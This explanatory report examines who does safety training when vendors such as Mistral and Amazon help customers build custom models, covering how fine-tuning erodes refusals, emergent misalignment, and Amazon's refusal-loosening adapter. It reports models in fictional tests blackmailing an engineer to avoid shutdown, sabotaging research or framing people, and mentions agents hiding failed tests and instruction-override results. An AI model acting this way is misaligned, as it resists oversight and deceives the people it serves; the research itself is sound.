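# Who is responsible for safety training when vendors help customers build their own AI models

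## Custom pretraining and the safety work a new model needs

Custom pretraining means training a large language model on one organisation's own data, either from scratch or by continuing to train a model that an AI company has already built. The customers are mostly governments and large firms with material that public models were not trained on, such as police procedures, engineering manuals or decades of in-house code. Few of them can train a model alone, so AI companies, the vendors, sell them the software, the training methods, the starting model and often staff time.

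With an ordinary AI service, one company trains the model, tests it and can change it when something goes wrong. Customisation splits that work between the vendor and the customer. A customised model may behave differently from anything its vendor has tested, and if it runs on the customer's own machines, the vendor may never see it. Someone still has to teach the new model what to refuse, test whether it does so and look for ways to bypass its refusals. The amount of this work depends largely on the stage of training at which the customer gets involved.

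### The stages of training

A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete account of this process for six openly released models. The largest began with pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pretraining takes most of the computing power and gives a model most of its knowledge.

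Mid-training followed, repeating the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents and records of software agents at work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. The stage is now common in frontier models, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

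Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout these stages, and anyone who holds a checkpoint can resume training from it. The K2 Team, for example, released 380 checkpoints.

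Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, behave honestly and stay within its instructions. It usually happens in post-training, because a model fresh from pretraining just continues whatever text it receives. For example, *Apertus* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning taught the first version of the Swiss public model Apertus to hold a conversation, and an alignment stage then adjusted it to human preferences and a written charter of values.

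Safety data can make up a very small share of post-training. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) finds about 16,000 refusal examples among the 3.7 million text conversations used for supervised fine-tuning of the later Apertus 1.5, or under 0.5 per cent. Another stage, with 349,300 prompts on mathematics, code and similar subjects, contains no safety prompts. A final stage uses 8,354 prompts from a safety dataset, but only the smaller of the two released models went through it. A developer can evidently skip a stage that provides much of the safety training and still have a model that answers fluently. More safety training is not always better. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose sharply over the alignment stages, so someone has to decide how much caution is acceptable to users.

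Some researchers now also put safety material into pretraining, because safety added in post-training is often fragile and ordinary further training can accidentally undo it (*Can Native Safety Travel?*, 2026). *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) therefore measures safety after pretraining, after standard post-training, and again after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The last measurement is closest to a customer's situation.

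Developers check a model through evaluations and red-teaming as well as training it. An evaluation scores what a model can do or how it behaves on a set of prepared questions, and developers run evaluations at every stage (the K2 Team checked safety at the end). Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs that make the model misbehave, including inputs nobody had thought to test. Results for the starting model do not carry over to the customised one, because further training has changed the weights.

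### How far back the customer starts

Mistral, a French AI company, advertises customisation "from fine tuning to full pre-training" in *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control*. The lightest option is fine-tuning through an interface. The customer uploads examples, and the vendor's servers use them to adjust a finished model, which usually stays hosted there. The vendor has already done a full round of safety training on that model, and it keeps some control over what happens next.

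Continued pretraining goes deeper because it trains an existing model on a large new body of text before post-training begins. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which serves the police, prisons and other public safety agencies, did this with Mistral to make a model called Phoenix. According to their joint *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), they trained a base checkpoint of Mistral Medium 3.1 on 1 trillion tokens weighted towards Singapore and Southeast Asia, then on a further 250 billion tokens to teach it to handle long documents. They then carried out post-training themselves, using about 16 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, 22 billion on Singapore's law, policy and culture, and 5 billion for preference optimisation.

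A customer can also start from a checkpoint taken before the vendor finished pretraining, which Amazon offers through its Nova Forge service, or pretrain a model from scratch without building on a vendor's model. According to Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI*, DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's largest defence research organisation, wanted to be able to pretrain from scratch. DSO had already pretrained its own models and came to Mistral for experience with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model for each token.

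The earlier in training the customer starts, the less of the vendor's safety training the new model tends to inherit. When HTX and Mistral fine-tuned Phoenix, they mixed in about 10 per cent of pretraining data, partly for "safety retention", and trained the model to imitate the larger Mistral Large 3. This may well have passed on some of Mistral's choices about behaviour, but a customer cannot assume that it will. The safety of a model trained from scratch depends only on its data and its own post-training.

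### What Mistral sells as Forge

Mistral launched Forge, its product for this kind of work, in March 2026. In the launch post, Mistral says Forge supports pretraining on a customer's internal documents, post-training, and reinforcement learning that aligns models with the customer's policies. Mistral also names six organisations that had already trained models with Forge: DSO, HTX, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Ericsson, the European Space Agency and the consultancy Reply. Some of these projects predate Forge. HTX began working with Mistral in March 2025, and the tools DSO used became part of Forge only later.

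Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that training can run on Mistral's clusters, on capacity that Mistral reserves for the customer, or entirely in the customer's own data centre. Customers who use their own machines pay Mistral nothing for computing, she said. They pay a licence fee for the platform, with optional charges for data work and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral employees who work inside the customer's team. When training runs on the customer's clusters, Salamanca said, "we don't see anything of it". That privacy is a large part of the appeal for a bank or a defence ministry. But it also means that the people with the most experience of training such models may not see the result unless the customer pays for their help.

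In the launch post, Mistral says customers can test models against "internal benchmarks, compliance rules, and domain-specific tasks" before using them, and can govern them by their own policies and evaluation standards. It does not say who is responsible for safety training or red-teaming. Mistral's product page, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, adds synthetic examples to "reduce unsafe outputs", alerts when behaviour drifts, and the option to roll back to an earlier version, but it does not mention red-teaming either. The page also promotes testing against business results over "generic benchmarks". This seems doubtful advice for safety, because the standard public collections of harmful requests are generic benchmarks, and a customer who tests only for business performance would skip them.

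Automation could open a similar gap. Mistral designed Forge so that a software agent can run the fine-tuning from plain English instructions, while the platform monitors for decline on the benchmarks the customer cares about. That makes it easier to alter a model without a specialist. If those benchmarks don't include a refusal test, the platform won't detect a loss of refusals.

None of this proves that Mistral neglects safety in its projects. Launch posts are marketing, and any safety duty would be in the contract. dig.watch's *Singapore’s HTX boosts Home Team AI capabilities with Mistral partnership* mentions that HTX and Mistral together developed a safety benchmark for evaluating model behaviour, so the vendor took part in the testing in at least one case. Still, Mistral's general offer leans towards making the customer responsible. Mistral writes "You own the result" on its consulting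 services page, *Partnering with ambitious enterprises at the frontier*.

It is unclear how many organisations will take up the offer. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* (2026) reported that analysts expected limited adoption at first because of the money and expertise training requires. Other vendors evidently see a market. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Salesforce Launches Missionforce Foundry for Secure Government AI* reported a rival platform that lets government agencies train and fine-tune models inside their own security perimeter, including on networks with no outside connection.

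### The tasks somebody must do

The safety work on a customised model consists of nine tasks. Some need machine-learning specialists, and some need people who know the customer's field. The tasks also differ in the access they require, from no access to the model to access to its weights.

| Task | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the starting checkpoint | Understanding of how earlier training shaped each candidate | The vendor's training records and test results |
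| Filter the training data | Building classifiers; enough subject knowledge to tell dangerous material from useful material | The customer's raw data |
| Decide what the model should refuse | Knowledge of the law, the customer's policies and the users' work | The users and those whom errors would harm; no access to the model |
| Train that behaviour | Post-training expertise; writing and ranking example answers | Weights, training software and computing power |
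| Test it | Designing and scoring evaluations in the users' languages | The model as users will receive it, with its tools and instructions |
| Red-team it | Experience of attacks; specialists in fields such as weapons or cybersecurity | The running model, preferably its weights; security clearance if the data is secret |
| Approve release | Judgement of risk and the ability to read test results critically | All the results, and the authority to stop deployment |
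| Monitor it in use | Recognising misuse and gradual changes in behaviour | Records of real conversations and actions |
| Repair it | Diagnosis, then post-training again | Weights, earlier checkpoints and the cases that failed |

The first task is choosing which model to start from. Timothée Lacroix, a Mistral co-founder, said in BusinessGhana's article *Mistral bets on build your own AI* that Mistral advises on this choice but the customer decides. The customer's decision therefore depends on knowledge the vendor holds.

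Phoenix is the best-documented example of this safety work. HTX and Mistral filtered the training data with lists of blocked websites and with classifiers that scanned text and images for explicit or otherwise unwanted content. After consulting "key stakeholders", they recorded the rules for the model's behaviour in a Model Policy Document. Human annotators ranked pairs of answers on six qualities, including clarity, formatting and avoiding harm.

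One set of tests paired images of Singapore with harmful requests, either stated plainly or combined with a claim of official authority, emotional pressure, a realistic local scenario or an academic tone. Phoenix refused 97.6 per cent of them. In other tests, attempts to override its instructions succeeded 6 per cent of the time, and it revealed its hidden instructions in 8 per cent of cases. These figures are useful, and most customers publish less. But HTX and Mistral wrote the policy, built the model and designed the local tests, and they report no red-teaming by outsiders and no tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* lists 19 core contributors from HTX and eight from Mistral, but doesn't indicate which of them did the safety training or who approved the release.

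Local knowledge matters for safety testing. Before the release of Apertus 1.5, its developers checked the model's safety by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* points out that they left out Romansh and Swiss German, although the model comes from Switzerland. A vendor in another country is even less likely to have staff who can test in the languages for which a customer wanted its own model.

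After release, the ability to monitor and fix a model depends more on access than on skill. HTX runs Phoenix as a handed-over model, so it holds the weights and operates the model itself, on infrastructure cut off from the internet. Mistral's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026) stresses that HTX keeps control of the models, the infrastructure and the knowledge. Only HTX, or someone it gives access to, can read the usage records and notice that the model is failing. Mistral may be better able to find the cause and retrain the model, but HTX would have to share the failing cases and the current weights. A vendor that hosts the model could do much of this without being asked, if the customer lets it read the records.

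One party may have the skill to do a task and another the access, while the duty to do it lies with a third party or with nobody. Skill, access and duty therefore need to be considered separately for each task.

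## What further training does to a model's safety behaviour

A vendor's safety tests do not cover a customised model, because customisation changes the weights. Further training rewards the model for doing better on the customer's examples, and unless those include refusals, nothing rewards it for continuing to refuse. The risk depends on whether the customer retrains a finished model, starts from an unfinished checkpoint or builds a model from scratch.

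### Retraining a finished model

Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training data can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary, widely used datasets could make it less safe, although harmful data did more damage. They warned that existing safeguards covered how people used a finished model but not what happened when customers retrained it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know they are deploying a less safe model. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the same researchers also reproduced the loss of safety in the family of Mistral-7B, a small open model from the company that now sells Forge.

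One reason for this fragility may be that safety training leaves much of the model unchanged. *Can Native Safety Travel?* points out that it uses far less data than pretraining and often alters the weights only slightly. In later work, Qi and colleagues traced the problem to the first few tokens of an answer. A model can learn to refuse largely by learning how to start its answer, for example with an apology. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples that go straight to the answer then makes that opening less likely.

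*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model that learns several tasks in turn to get worse at the earlier ones. Safety is the earlier task here, and the customer's data is the later one. If θ_safe stands for the vendor's weights, θ* for the customised weights and L_safe for the model's error on the safety data, the customised model should satisfy

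L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe)

while also improving on the customer's data. Ordinary fine-tuning pursues only the improvement. Checking the condition exactly takes the original safety data, which a customer may not have.

The clearest evidence on specialised models comes from comparing each one with the model it started from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) did this for II-Medical, two medical models fine-tuned from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The benchmark tests medical safety in Japanese, using conversations in which the user tries over several turns to get an unsafe answer. After fine-tuning, the safety score (higher is safer) fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion, which lost more but was still the safer of the two.

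Further training does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The result for Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. The paper concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety, but that developers have to design for it.

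*TRIDENT* (2025) provides similar evidence for medicine, law and finance. It tested 19 general and specialised models against principles drawn from the professional codes of American doctors and lawyers and of investment analysts. Strong general models could meet basic expectations, but specialised ones often failed. This is weaker evidence about the effect of further training, since a specialised model may do badly only because it started from a weaker model.

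Some measured losses in safety are small. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance. The main safety measure was the attack success rate, the share of 200 plainly worded harmful requests that a model did not refuse. It rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points in the safety-trained models. The largest rise was 10.3 points, in Google's Gemma-2 2B after training on medical exam and research questions. Gemma also became more likely to accept common falsehoods after healthcare and finance training, while Meta's Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly on that test after legal and finance training. Paramkusham trained less than half a per cent of each model's weights, so these results may understate the losses when a customer retrains the whole model.

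Even training on a subject unrelated to safety can have a larger effect. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went through standard safety post-training and was then trained to solve school mathematics problems. The mathematics training raised the success rate of attacks on the model by 11.58 points, averaged over four benchmarks. Customers also tend to retrain more than once as their data changes. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that adapting a model to several domains in turn compounds the loss of safety, and that existing defences deal with only one adaptation.

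Fine-tuning can also weaken a guard model, a separate model that a customer might use to screen requests and answers. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning guard models on harmless general instructions raised the overall attack success rate from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent. The increase was 13 points on one benchmark and only 3.2 on another, so a customer who ran just the second could have thought the change minor.

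A customer who tests a model only with plainly worded harmful requests can also miss weaknesses. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a medical version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat. It refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but an automated attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time. These results do not show how much of the weakness came from the medical training.

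Scoring errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. Paramkusham's scoring program at first missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe, which inflated one model's attack success rate several times over and made its safety appear to have collapsed. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in results even after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence in either direction. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the model will be used in, including languages absent from the new training data.

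### Emergent misalignment

Further training can do more than weaken refusals. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as code with security flaws, could make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which they called emergent misalignment. A customer might conceivably cause this by accident, for instance by training on decades of in-house code without removing known flaws. It is much less clear whether a realistic mixture of mostly sound code would have this effect.

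*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other subjects, during reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. The last result matters for customers who start early in training, because it means the problem is not only the loss of earlier safety training. The researchers linked the effect to patterns of internal activity associated with undesirable characters, including a "toxic persona". Monitoring that pattern sometimes revealed a bad training run before the model's sampled answers did. Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data, even data unrelated to safety, could reverse the effect.

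The effect can be large when researchers set out to produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a test of three narrowly trained models on 168 prompts from outside the training subject, with eight answers sampled per prompt. The model trained on medical material gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5 per cent, and the one trained on sports 27.3 per cent. These models were made to study misalignment, so the rates are a poor guide to an ordinary customer project.

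*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models showed the problem consistently. They came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with model size (correlation 0.67). Most other research uses models far too small to show the effect reliably, so customers who pay for a large model may be more exposed to it than those experiments suggest.

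The same paper found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training earlier avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. This requires someone to save checkpoints during training and test each one for safety as well as task progress. Customers who fine-tune through a vendor's interface may not have those checkpoints. For them, the paper suggests a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step), which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance.

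### Starting from an unfinished checkpoint

A checkpoint from before post-training has few learned refusals for further training to remove. But after the customer has trained it on a large amount of new text, later safety training may not work as well as it did on the vendor's own model.

Direct measurements of safety after continued pretraining are scarce. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) comes closest. It examined Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain general models on large amounts of code and mathematics. The models forgot a low to moderate amount of their earlier knowledge. Larger models forgot less, and the mathematics models forgot more than the coding ones. These results are fairly reassuring for a customer who wants to keep general abilities, but the study measured knowledge, and a model's behaviour can change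 even when it keeps its knowledge.

A vendor's standard post-training may not have its usual effect on a checkpoint that has been trained further on a customer's documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a model should behave, after pretraining but before alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on which documents were used in the earlier stage. A customer's engineering manuals do not describe how an AI should behave, so they would probably have less influence. Still, text added at this stage can change how later training affects a model, so a vendor that reuses its standard recipe would need to check the result.

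Pretraining also seems to matter when a model faces a situation that its safety training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using software tools to act on its own. The researchers concluded that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, probably including material from science fiction.

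Customers routinely give the model a new name. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model was detaching from the character that safety training had taught it. They changed only the name in the prompt and did not retrain the model under a new identity, so the result may not apply to a product like Phoenix. But it suggests that a new name and new tools could weaken safety training even before anyone changes the weights.

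One advantage of starting from an unfinished checkpoint is that the customer can add its own material first and leave safety training until last. In an experiment cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ung and colleagues found that a model lost more safety when it learned an ordinary task after safety training than when it learned the task first. A customer that fine-tunes a finished model is training in the less favourable order, unless it repeats the safety training afterwards.

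### Building safety into a new model

A customer that pretrains from scratch has no safety behaviour to preserve, but it controls all the data and can include safety material from the start. A vendor could also include safety material when pretraining the checkpoints it sells.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) found that removing harmful text from pretraining data can make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues pretrained models on different versions of the data, fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems and then measured the attack success rate. Training only on the safe part of the data made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Adding responsibly rewritten versions of the unsafe material made them substantially safer. For their model SafeLM, they rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safer text with more context, and turned the worst pages into refusals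 and educational articles. Removing harmful text may reduce safety because a model that never encounters a harmful subject has no chance to learn how to handle it.

O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering pretraining data can give open models safeguards that resist later tampering. This result and that of Maini and colleagues seem opposed, but they are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues aimed to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, while Maini and colleagues wanted to teach a model how to respond. Filtering is less reliable for a customised model, because a pharmaceutical company or a defence laboratory may hold the material that the vendor removed, and training on it could put the knowledge back. Anthropic is studying a possible solution that confines such knowledge to separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off.

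Even perfectly filtered training data may not be enough to make a model safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can combine harmless facts and reason its way to harmful behaviour. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety at regular points in the pretraining text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how pretraining text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters, some with extra documents in which AI systems behave well. The extra documents cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. The difference shrank after post-training but did not disappear. The models trained on them scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on tests of general ability, but pretraining was too expensive to repeat enough times to tell how much of that drop was chance.

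SafeLM shows both the benefit of safety pretraining and a greater drawback. After the same safety post-training and then the mathematics fine-tuning, SafeLM kept most of its refusals, while the ordinary model of the same size lost many. But SafeLM averaged only 27.42 per cent on three tests of general ability, which few customers would accept.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* tries to pass SafeLM's resilience on to more capable models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. The ordinary model writes answers to safety prompts and learns from the probabilities SafeLM would have given to each next token. Fine-tuning on mathematics then raised the ordinary model's attack success rate by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 after safety post-training alone, and the model averaged 48.20 per cent on the tests of general ability. The method also helped larger models from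 another family, up to Llama-3-8B. It could let a customer benefit from safety pretraining without paying for it, although 8 billion parameters is small compared with the models that showed emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

### Repairing a customised model

Most customers will not pretrain from scratch, so they need ways to protect or restore safety during later training. The cheapest is to mix other data into the customer's examples, as HTX and Mistral did with Phoenix. *Lost in Refusal* suggests giving the original model harmful requests, taking a few dozen of its refusals and adding five copies of each to the training data. It also advises checking whether the retrained model refuses too many harmless requests.

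Adding the wrong safety data can make a model less safe. Paramkusham mixed in 4,000 to 5,000 answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, which made up between 7 and 30 per cent of the training examples. The attack success rate was 9.6 points higher on average than with ordinary fine-tuning, and as much as 45 points higher in individual cases. One possible reason is that answers from another model may pull a model away from its existing behaviour, which its own refusals would reinforce. These were very small models and the results varied a good deal between runs, but a customer should not assume that a dataset will help because it is labelled as safety data.

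Repeating safety post-training after the customer's training is more expensive. Chhabra and colleagues note that it often requires preference data from the customer's field, which may not exist. A small amount of safety post-training may also have little effect. When Paramkusham ran preference optimisation on 5,000 pairs of answers from the same public dataset, the attack success rate hardly changed.

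Chhabra and colleagues propose a repair that needs no further training. They compare the original safety-trained model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a pattern associated with refusal, then strengthen that pattern in the customised model's weights. The full method is designed to act mainly on harmful requests, so that ordinary answers change little. In a preliminary test on the medical Llama model, a simpler version cut the success rate of the automated attack from 31 to 4 per cent, but that of another attack only from 18.4 to 10.8 per cent. The repair requires the weights of both the original and the customised model. A vendor that hosts the customised model has both, but a customer that runs its own model might have only the customised version, and a vendor that never sees the customised model has only the original.

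Safety training is more useful if, besides restoring refusals, it improves behaviour in situations its examples don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with commercial models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, in three fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved properly reduced the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

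The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test: conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Training on the test-like scenarios raised the test score without a matching improvement in the audit. A customer that trains a model to pass its own safety test could therefore get a good score from a model that is little safer, and the test would no longer reveal the problem.

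Writing good examples took considerable expertise. Claude drafted the dilemmas and answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent rather than about 1 per cent. A customer could copy the procedure but would need a comparably clear account of the behaviour it wants and a model good enough to apply it. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a smaller Claude model.

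Anthropic's researchers do not consider the problem solved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier work, in which only some kinds of data had broad effects. Kutasov and colleagues also lack systematic evidence about how their methods behave at different scales, and they caution that another organisation's base model may respond differently. A customised model is such a case, and the team in charge of it is usually less experienced.

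Automation may narrow the gap in expertise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design safety post-training for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single specialised chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one used to develop them. But every problem already had a public benchmark that the agents could use to measure progress. A customer whose model fails in a way specific to that customer's work would first have to notice the failure and build a test for it.

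## Safety tools vendors supply, and what they can still see

How much safety work a vendor can do depends largely on where the customised model runs. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can filter its answers, look for misuse and shut it off. With a handed-over model, the customer holds the weights, so the vendor can still offer tools and advice but can't make the customer use them. Amazon sells both kinds and publishes fairly detailed documentation, which makes the difference easier to see.

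### Amazon Nova Forge

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched Nova Forge in December 2025. Customers use it to build on Nova, Amazon's family of language models. It is unrelated to Mistral's Forge. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, Amazon's Nova team must approve each subscription, so Amazon at least knows who its customers are before they get the checkpoints.

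Nova Forge customers can start from a pretraining, mid-training or post-training checkpoint, according to AWS's launch post, *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*. AWS's current product page, *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, recommends the earliest checkpoint to customers with large volumes of unstructured text, because the model is then "at its peak for learning new domains". That is sensible advice for teaching a model new facts. But Nova learns its refusals in post-training, according to AWS's *Teaching models to forget*, so the advice directs the customers with the most text to the checkpoint with the least safety training.

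Customers can mix their own data with Amazon's curated training data at every stage. In the launch post, AWS says this helps preserve the model's "safety benefits" along with its general skills. That is plausible, since HTX and Mistral mixed in pretraining data partly for the same reason. But the post gives no measurements, and adding safety data made some of Paramkusham's small models less safe. The effect on safety depends largely on what Amazon's data contains. A sample configuration in AWS's *Customizing with SageMaker Python SDK* sets the customer's share at 70 per cent and divides the rest among code, reasoning and instruction-following. The instruction-following data may include some refusals, but a customer who copied the sample would add nothing labelled as safety data.

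Forge also supports reinforcement learning with a scoring system that runs in the customer's own environment. A chemistry program might score molecules that the model designs, or a robot simulator might penalise collisions. Amazon supplies the training software, but the customer's scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens, and Amazon may not know what those scores are based on. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company, has used Forge to predict the properties of molecules and is now moving on to generating new ones. Judging whether the scoring could favour hazardous molecules would require a chemist.

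Forge's main safety product is its responsible AI toolkit. According to AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*, customers can use the toolkit to align a model with Amazon's guidelines during training and to moderate the model's answers after deployment. Customers also choose their own tests. The built-in benchmarks that AWS names measure knowledge and reasoning, not refusals, but customers can add other benchmarks, have a language model judge the answers, or write their own scoring program.

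In *Responsible use*, its guidance for the first generation of Nova models, AWS calls safety "a shared responsibility". Amazon is responsible for aligning its models with its own policies. Customers who use Nova for consequential decisions must assess the risks and add human oversight, testing and other safeguards. This division is reasonable for a model that Amazon has finished, but it is harder to apply to a Forge model because the customer's training can undo Amazon's alignment.

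### Relaxing the model's refusals

Some customers have good reasons to want fewer refusals. AWS's examples are a media company summarising scripts with mature language, a security firm simulating attacks and a legal team working through sensitive evidence. Since October 2025, customers with "approved business use cases" have been able to loosen Amazon's content moderation, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). The announcement gives no criteria for approval and refers customers to their account managers.

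The settings cover four areas, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* defines as follows:

- Safety: dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
- Sensitive content: profanity, nudity and bullying.
- Fairness: bias and culture.
- Security: malware and other malicious content.

Amazon lets customers loosen the controls on security alone, on the other three areas together, or on all four. A broadcaster that only needs the model to handle swearing would therefore seem to get looser rules on weapons and drugs as well. Amazon keeps some controls on for everyone, including those that prevent harm to children and protect privacy.

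To loosen the settings, Amazon changes both the refusals that Nova learned in training and a second model that moderates Nova's answers. Nova's safety training taught it to prefer refusals over answers in these areas. Amazon reverses that preference by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones without changing them, to make the model prefer useful answers. Amazon gives approved customers the finished adapter and adjusts the moderation to match.

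In Amazon's tests on a model called Nova 2 Lite, the adapter cut refusals from 86.5 to 32.8 per cent of prompts in the safety area and from 91.6 to 45.7 per cent in security. Refusals of a set of red-team prompts fell from 98.1 to 47 per cent. Scores for following instructions, mathematics and coding fell by less than two percentage points. This is what the product should do for an approved customer. The results also fit the research on how fragile refusals are, since a small adapter removed at least half of them in every category with little effect on the model's general abilities.

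AWS says the model behaves exactly as before in areas the customer has not adjusted, but the published results do not test this. They cover the four adjustable areas and the red-team prompts, whose content AWS does not describe. They do not cover child protection or privacy. The work on emergent misalignment found that narrow training can have wide effects, so an approved customer would be wise to test those two areas itself.

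Approval is also a limited safeguard because it controls only access to Amazon's ready-made adapter and to looser moderation of answers. A customer who is already training a Forge model can still weaken the model's refusals with its own data, deliberately or by accident. The remaining protection is then whatever checks run on the answers. AWS lists the adjustable settings only for the first-generation Nova Lite and Nova Pro, although the published tests used Nova 2 Lite. A customer building on a newer model would therefore have to ask AWS which checks apply.

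### What Amazon monitors

AWS also looks for misuse after a customer deploys a Forge model on SageMaker, its platform for training and running models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes an automated process in which classifiers can examine what users send and what the model answers, and label each type of harm with a level of confidence. AWS then looks for recurring patterns. If it finds a possible violation of its rules, it may ask the customer for information, and it may suspend a customer who does not respond or comply. SageMaker can also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and AWS may report them to the authorities.

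Nobody at AWS reads the conversations, and SageMaker does not store them. Many customers will want this privacy, but it means AWS may know its classifiers have repeatedly flagged a model and still be unable to see what happened. It has to ask the customer, who may not have kept the records. Bedrock, the AWS service through which most customers use finished models, works similarly. In its guidance for the first Nova models, AWS says that Bedrock does not store or review prompts and answers, though customers can save them in their own storage.

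The classifiers detect content that breaks AWS's rules, such as incitement to violence. They are much less likely to detect a model that politely gives a benefits office the wrong advice, or a coding agent that hides a failed test. Finding those problems usually requires reading the conversation and knowing the right answer. Amazon has promised not to read the records, so hosting a model gives it less of a monitoring advantage than one might expect. However, AWS may compile anonymised classifier results across customers, which no single customer can see, and these could reveal a problem that appears in several customers' models.

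### Where a Nova model can run

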